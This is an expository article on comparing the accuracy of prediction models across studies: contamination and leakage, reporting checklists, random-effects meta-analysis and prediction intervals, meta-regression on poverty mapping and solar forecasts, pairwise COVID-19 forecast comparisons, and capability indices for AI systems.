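In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to test image-recognition models. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their order stayed much the same. Years of reuse had therefore not made the rankings meaningless, although the original scores overstated accuracy on similar new photographs.

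Pretrained models create a newer risk of contamination, a form of leakage, because their training data may include the benchmark itself. Lago and colleagues' datasets have been public since 2021, and *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) is one of the papers that now test a pretrained model on them. Lipiecki and Weron left out a model called PriceFM because its training data included European prices up to 2024, which overlapped with most of their test period.

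The researchers couldn't rule out that the models pretrained partly on real data had already seen the test prices. They tested the standard version of Chronos-2 against one of the same size pretrained only on artificial data. The artificial-data version had a slightly lower MAE in Germany (15.77 against 16.13) and Poland (14.61 against 14.76), and a slightly higher one in Spain (13.23 against 12.94). If the standard version had memorised the test prices, it should have been clearly more accurate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the artificial data may have been better training material.

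The safest test uses outcomes from after the model's release. Hornek and colleagues tested on prices from 2024, but some of their models came out in November or December of that year. Those models' training data could therefore include prices from much of the test year, though the release dates don't show that it does.

### What to publish so that others can compare

Reporting guidelines cover much of what later researchers need. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for medical prediction models, authors should report where and when they collected the data, who the participants were, and whether the data and code are available. They should also report scores with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. REFORMS, a set of 32 questions from the same year, covers science based on machine learning more broadly. It includes questions on how researchers divided the data,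 why they believe there is no leakage, whether they used suitable baselines and how far their claims apply beyond the sample.

Lago and colleagues give a more specific checklist for electricity prices: at least a year of test data, several markets, the exact dates of the split, the relative MAE and a significance test against a strong open-source model.

For comparisons with future studies, the most useful thing to publish is a file with the prediction, actual outcome, date and region for every test case. Other researchers can then calculate any score, add their own baseline, weight the cases to match another population or run a paired test against a new model. A few summary figures are still worth printing in the paper:

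| Figure | Use in a later comparison |
|---|---|
| Mean and SD of the test outcomes, and the training mean | Checking which formula produced R², and allowing for the outcome's spread |
| Error of a named baseline on the same test cases | Calculating skill scores |
| Number of cases, mean outcome, SD, MAE and RMSE for each region and year | Matching places and periods, and separating differences within regions from differences between them |
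| Number of independent groups, such as villages or patients | Estimating the uncertainty of the score |

When privacy rules prevent researchers from releasing individual cases, the figures for each region are enough to reconstruct the pooled score:

pooled R² = 1 − Σ n_g × RMSE_g² / Σ n_g × [SD_g² + (ȳ_g − ȳ)²]

Here n_g is the number of test cases in region g, ȳ_g is their mean outcome, SD_g is the standard deviation of their outcomes (dividing by n_g), and ȳ is the mean outcome across all test cases. A later study that covers only some of the regions can use the same formula to calculate the earlier model's R² for those regions.

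## Combining published scores statistically

Often nobody can rerun the models because the data or code are unavailable, and a reviewer has only the published scores. Random-effects meta-analysis averages such scores and estimates how much they vary from one setting to another. It treats the score in study i as

scoreᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average over all settings, uᵢ is how far the true score in study i's setting lies from that average, and eᵢ is sampling error. The standard deviation of the uᵢ is called τ (tau). A larger test set shrinks eᵢ but not uᵢ.

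### From published scores to a prediction interval

The calculation usually starts by transforming the scores, because a score with an upper limit of 1 can't vary symmetrically close to that limit. For the AUC, the usual choice is the logit, ln[AUC/(1 − AUC)]. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that predict the success of fertility treatment, works out the standard error from each study's published 95% interval, which runs from L to U:

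SE = [logit(U) − logit(L)] / (2 × 1.96)

R² can be negative, and negative values have no logit. One alternative is ln(1 − R²), the log of the share of the baseline's squared error that remains. The standard error of this log is about 2√(R²/n), based on the short formula for the standard error of R². For MAEs in the same units, reviewers can average the logs.

Each study then gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

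Suppose τ is 0.15, and a large study has a standard error of 0.02 and a small one 0.10. The large study would count 25 times as much as the small one if the weights ignored τ², but counts only 1.4 times as much when they include it, because even a very precise study covers only one setting. The nearly equal weights also give small studies more influence, so selective publication biases the pooled score more.

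Software estimates τ by checking how much more the scores differ than sampling error alone would explain. The 95% prediction interval for the true score in a new setting is then

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ̂)²)

where μ̂ is the weighted average and t is about 2 when there are many studies. Take a mean R² of 0.60 and a τ of 0.15, with test sets so large that sampling error hardly matters. For simplicity, the table leaves R² untransformed.

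| Number of studies | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.30 to 0.90 |

With 100 studies, the mean is known to within 0.03, yet a new study could plausibly land anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Further studies would barely narrow that range. Someone who wants to use such a model in a new region learns little from the average. (The impossible upper limit of 1.12 comes from skipping the transformation.)

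Published meta-analyses show the same contrast between confidence and prediction intervals. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pooled 34 reports on models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The average AUC was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. On the logit scale, the average is 2.35 and τ is 0.82, so the prediction interval runs from 0.67 to 4.04. Converting those limits back to AUCs gives the published interval, which extends much further below the average than above it.

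Many meta-analyses also report I², the share of the variation between scores that sampling error doesn't explain. It is a poor measure of how much true scores differ between settings, because it also depends on the size of the studies. With a τ of 0.15, I² is 98% if the typical standard error is 0.02 and 69% if it is 0.10, although the true scores vary equally in both cases. τ and the prediction interval are better measures of this variation.

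Leaving out the weakest studies may not make the results much more consistent. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* found a prediction interval for the AUC of 0.512 to 0.934 from 35 estimates. Without the nine estimates at high risk of bias, the interval was still 0.552 to 0.917. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), a review of 1,063 studies, found that I² stayed above 98% among the better-conducted studies.

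### When one model is tested many times

Those meta-analyses combine different models, so some of the variation comes from the models. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction* (Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the AUC of a single model varies between places, using 1,603 external validations of 469 models for patients with, or at risk of, cardiovascular disease. The average τ was 0.055. Even a τ of 0.05 means the prediction interval extends at least 0.10 either side of the mean AUC, however many validations there have been.

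One example is CRUSADE, a risk model for patients with angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart). Its first external validation gave an AUC of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). Eight more validations followed, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.81. The average of all nine was 0.69, and the prediction interval ran from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.89.

About half of the 469 models had only one external validation, which isn't enough to estimate τ. Standard software then sets τ to zero, and the prediction interval comes out far too narrow. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that simply using the average τ of 0.055 from the other models largely solves this. With one validation, τ² enters the formula twice, because both the hospital already tested and the next one differ from the average:

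0.82 ± 1.96 × √(0.0255² + 2 × 0.055²) = 0.66 to 0.98

Here 0.0255 is the standard error of CRUSADE's first AUC. Only four of the eight later estimates fell inside even this wider interval. CRUSADE was unusually variable, with an estimated τ of 0.09, and the later estimates also have sampling error.

A high first result is also likely to be partly luck. The models' average AUCs centred on 0.73 with an SD of 0.07, so a better estimate of CRUSADE's AUC after its first validation would have been about 0.78. The values of 0.055 and 0.73 are for cardiovascular AUCs, and other fields would need their own values.

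### Meta-regression and satellite maps of poverty

Meta-regression tries to explain why scores differ. Each study, or each reported score, is one row of data, and the score is the outcome:

scoreᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × (deep learning) + β₂ × (asset index) + … + uᵢ + eᵢ

Hall, Dompae and colleagues (2023), in *A review of machine learning and satellite imagery for poverty prediction*, applied this idea to 60 papers from 2014 to 2021. Their outcome was the share of the variation in welfare that each paper's model explained, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.96 with a mean of 0.75. They recorded one result per paper and chose the best model where a paper had tried several. Their regression, a type designed for outcomes between 0 and 1, has no weights for the papers' precision. It gives these average effects, in percentage points:

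| Feature of the paper | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "hard" indicators such as assets, instead of "soft" ones such as income | +16.7 | 3.3 |
| Uses deep learning and other machine learning, instead of deep learning alone | +13.8 | 3.2 |
| Uses other machine learning, instead of deep learning | +6.4 | 3.6 |
| Each additional dataset | +3.8 | 1.0 |
| Each additional step in preparing the images | +1.6 | 0.9 |
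| Finer image resolution | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| Covers several countries instead of one | −1.1 | 3.1 |
| Each later year of publication | +0.4 | 1.0 |

Hall and colleagues recommend combining deep learning (neural networks with many layers) with other methods. They also conclude that in most cases researchers needn't pay for very detailed images. The data don't support either claim well.

Only seven papers used both kinds of method, and at least one of these, by Li and colleagues, compared the two instead of combining them. Because Hall and colleagues kept each paper's best result, a paper that used both kinds had more chances of a high score. Lee and Braithwaite's study of 25 countries, also among the seven, may have scores that are too high because of how it located the survey villages. At least two others mapped slums, which researchers usually score by the share of land classified correctly,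 so the outcome variable may mix different measures.

The result for resolution could also hide a real benefit. If papers that use more detailed images also tend to predict wealth for smaller areas, where R² is often lower, the gain from detail and the loss from smaller areas could cancel out. Blurring one study's images and retraining the same model would be a much better test of whether resolution matters.

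The effect of publication year is too uncertain to show whether accuracy is rising or falling. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.6 points a year to a rise of 2.4, which over seven years could mean a fall of about 11 points or a rise of about 17. This result therefore doesn't contradict Burke and colleagues, who concluded in *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* that accuracy appears to be improving.

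The advantage for "hard" indicators is more believable because it fits the gap between asset and consumption scores described earlier, though noisier surveys may again explain part of it.

### Why a coefficient for "deep learning" can mislead

Hall and colleagues didn't record whether each paper split its data at random or held out whole regions, how much wealth varied in the test set, or whether the paper predicted villages or districts. If papers that use deep learning also differ from the others in these ways, the coefficient for deep learning includes the effect of those differences.

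Suppose deep learning really raises R² by 0.05 on the same data, and holding out whole regions lowers it by 0.20. If 80% of the deep-learning papers hold out regions but only 20% of the others do, a regression that leaves out the type of split would estimate

0.05 − 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.07

With these invented numbers, deep learning would seem to lower R² by 0.07. Hall and colleagues' estimate for deep learning compared with other machine learning is similar, at −0.064, and a difference in data splits alone could produce a gap of that size.

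Differences in country and outcome can also distort comparisons between methods. Lee and Braithwaite's scores differed widely between countries even though the method stayed the same, so a method that researchers happened to use mostly in high-scoring countries would look more accurate because prediction is easier there. An analysis that records only whether a paper covers one country or several can't correct for this.

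A reviewer can add the missing variables if the papers report them. The fertility meta-analysis included external validation and risk of bias in its regression, and excluded from its average any models that used information from after a positive pregnancy test. But there are soon too few papers to cover every combination of variables. Two kinds of method, two kinds of outcome, two kinds of split, three sizes of unit and five groups of countries make 120 combinations, twice the number of papers that Hall and colleagues had. And if every deep-learning paper held out regions and no other paper did, no regression could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the split.

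### Solar power forecasts

The problem remains with a larger database. *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021), by Nguyen and Müsgens, examined 180 papers on forecasting the output of solar panels. Only 66 met the criteria for the database, which included reporting the forecast horizon, the test set and how they calculated the error. These 66 papers provided 1,136 error values. The table shows some of the estimated effects on the error, in percentage points.

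| Feature | All test sets (1,136 errors) | Test sets of at least a year (389 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model, compared with a classical one | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Machine learning, compared with a classical model | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Forecast more than 6 hours ahead, compared with up to 1 hour | +0.4 | +6.1 |
| Each later year of publication | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Across all test sets, forecasting a day ahead seems hardly more difficult than forecasting within the hour, which is implausible. Among the longer tests, forecasting a day ahead adds 6.1 points to the error. The two results probably differ because many papers tested their models on only a few days. Errors averaged 2.7% in tests of a single day and about 10% in the others. Nguyen and Müsgens suspect that some researchers picked favourable days, but weather also varies less within a single day than over a whole year.

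The regression also pools nine error measures without adjusting for which one a paper used. If a plant has a capacity of 100 kilowatts and an average output of 20, an RMSE of 5 kilowatts is 5% of capacity but 25% of average output. A method could therefore look accurate just because the researchers who favour it divide by capacity. Hybrid models still had lower errors on most measures when Nguyen and Müsgens plotted each measure separately, which makes the regression's finding about them more credible.

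The 1,136 errors aren't independent, since each paper supplied about 17. If the intraclass correlation within papers were 0.6, as in the review of additive models and neural networks described earlier, they would provide about as much information as 106 independent errors about the effect of anything constant within a paper, such as publication year. The standard error for publication year would rise from 0.11 to about 0.36. The estimate of −0.8 would still be more than twice its standard error, but weaker estimates might not be.

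Nguyen and Müsgens (2022) then repeated the analysis in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, using 4,687 skill scores from 188 papers. Using skill scores avoids the problem of different units. They ran a separate regression for each forecast horizon. The effects are again in percentage points, but here a positive number means a better score.

| Feature | Up to 1 hour | 1–6 hours | Over 6 hours |
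|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | +8.6 | −19.3 | −11.3 |
| Hybrid ensemble, which also combines several forecasts | +12.8 | +21.2 | +7.0 |
| Baseline that repeats the last value, instead of a stronger one | +15.9 | +51.5 | +10.7 |

Hybrid models had seemed the best choice at every horizon, but now they did well only at the shortest. Some of this change may be due to the different papers and definitions in the two databases. For forecasts 1–6 hours ahead, the choice of baseline affected the scores more than any type of model did. Climate also still affected the scores, so Nguyen and Müsgens recommend adjusting for it even when studies report skill scores.

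They also estimate that skill rose by 3 points from 2006 to 2019 and by 10 points from 2021 to 2022 alone. A jump that sudden may be due more to which papers came out in 2022 than to progress in forecasting.

### Linking models through shared test sets

The confounding shrinks if a regression gives every test set its own intercept. The estimated difference between two methods then comes only from test sets on which researchers tried both, or from chains of such comparisons. Suppose papers report these errors for two models:

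| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 15 | – | 12.5 |
| Model B | – | 12 | 20 | 16 |

Model A has the lower average, but on the one dataset they share, B's error is 20% lower. B's average is higher because it was tested on dataset 3, where errors are large. The model behind this comparison adds a term for each prediction model to a term for each dataset:

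log(error) = model's skill term + dataset's difficulty + noise

A lower skill term means a better model. Working in logs assumes that B's error is the same percentage below A's on every dataset, here 20%. The missing errors would then be 8 for B on dataset 1 (10 × 0.8) and 25 for A on dataset 3 (20 / 0.8). The average error over all three datasets is then 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B.

This reverses the ranking, but there is little evidence for it. Only the results on dataset 2, not those on datasets 1 and 3, are evidence of which model is better. If A was badly tuned in the paper that tested both models on dataset 2, the estimate for every dataset is wrong.

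Two models that share no dataset can be compared through a third model that was tested alongside each of them. If B's error is 20% lower than A's on one dataset, and C's is 10% lower than B's on another, C's error should be 28% lower than A's, since 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Each link adds uncertainty. If no chain of shared datasets connects two models, differences in their skill can't be distinguished from differences in the difficulty of their datasets.

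The method assumes that a dataset is equally difficult for every model. This can be checked against Lipiecki and Weron's study of electricity prices, in which TabPFN-3's MAE was 21% lower than LEAR's in Germany. If the same ratio held in Spain, where LEAR's MAE was 13.33, TabPFN-3's would be 10.5, which is fairly close to the actual 11.18.

The drug-response models of Partin and colleagues fail the same check. On the small CCLE dataset, GraphDRP left 25.4% of the variance unexplained and LightGBM 19.9%. On the much larger CTRPv2, LightGBM had an R² of 0.784. If the ratio of unexplained variance between the two models had stayed the same, GraphDRP's R² would have been 0.72, but it was 0.855. GraphDRP gained far more from the additional data than LightGBM did, so neither model has a single level of skill that applies to both datasets.

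### Pairwise comparisons of COVID-19 forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths from many research teams. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) evaluated 28 models, each with between 9,660 and 15,460 state-level forecasts. The weeks and places they covered differed between models, so a team that forecast mostly in weeks that were easier to predict would have had a good average score whatever its method.

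The hub therefore compared the models in pairs. *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, a later analysis of COVID-19 forecasts, describes the procedure:

1. For each pair of models, divide one model's average score by the other's, using only the forecasts that both made.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios to all the models.
3. Divide the result by the same figure for a baseline model.

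Suppose a baseline has errors of 16, 20 and 32 on the three datasets in the example above. Model A's error ratio is 12.5/18 = 0.69 to the baseline and 15/12 = 1.25 to B. Including A's ratio of 1 to itself, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.69 × 1.25 × 1, or 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.79 for B and 1.33 for the baseline. Dividing each model's mean by the baseline's gives final scores of 0.72 for A and 0.59 for B, so B ranks ahead of A.

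Cramer and colleagues applied this to the MAE and to the weighted interval score, which penalises forecast ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome. The hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had a relative interval score of 0.61, meaning its score was 39% lower than that of a baseline centred on the latest weekly count. Eighteen models beat the baseline, and the worst of all the models had a relative score of 3.17.

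These figures are averages over settings in which the models' relative accuracy varied a lot. The ensemble's relative score was 0.4 in New York but 0.9 in Vermont. One week ahead, 11 models had a lower average interval score than the baseline, while four weeks ahead, 19 did. Longer horizons were harder for every model, but especially for the baseline. Pairwise comparison can't correct for teams that skip the weeks in which they expect to do worse than their rivals.

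### Scores for AI systems

Developers of AI systems face the same problem because old and new systems are rarely tested on the same questions. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems and people estimate the probability of future events. Because its questions change over time, ForecastBench estimates each question's difficulty along with each forecaster's skill. A forecaster with a squared error of 0.20 on questions where others average 0.25 therefore rates higher than one with an error of 0.10 on questions where others average 0.08.

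The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Benchmark scores level off near 0% and 100%, so it uses an S-shaped curve instead of a simple sum:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−s × (C − D)])

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If C is one unit above D, the expected score is 73% when s is 1 and 88% when s is 2. The C values of an early system and a recent one can be compared even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as systems released between them link the two through shared benchmarks.

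The index still assigns each benchmark one difficulty for all systems. A system trained mainly to write software will score higher on programming tests than its general capability suggests, and so will a system on any benchmark whose answers were in its training data. Adding more programming benchmarks to the index would raise the first system's rank even though the system hadn't changed. One way to look for such problems is to leave out a benchmark, predict each system's score on it from its scores on the others, and check which systems do much better or worse than predicted.
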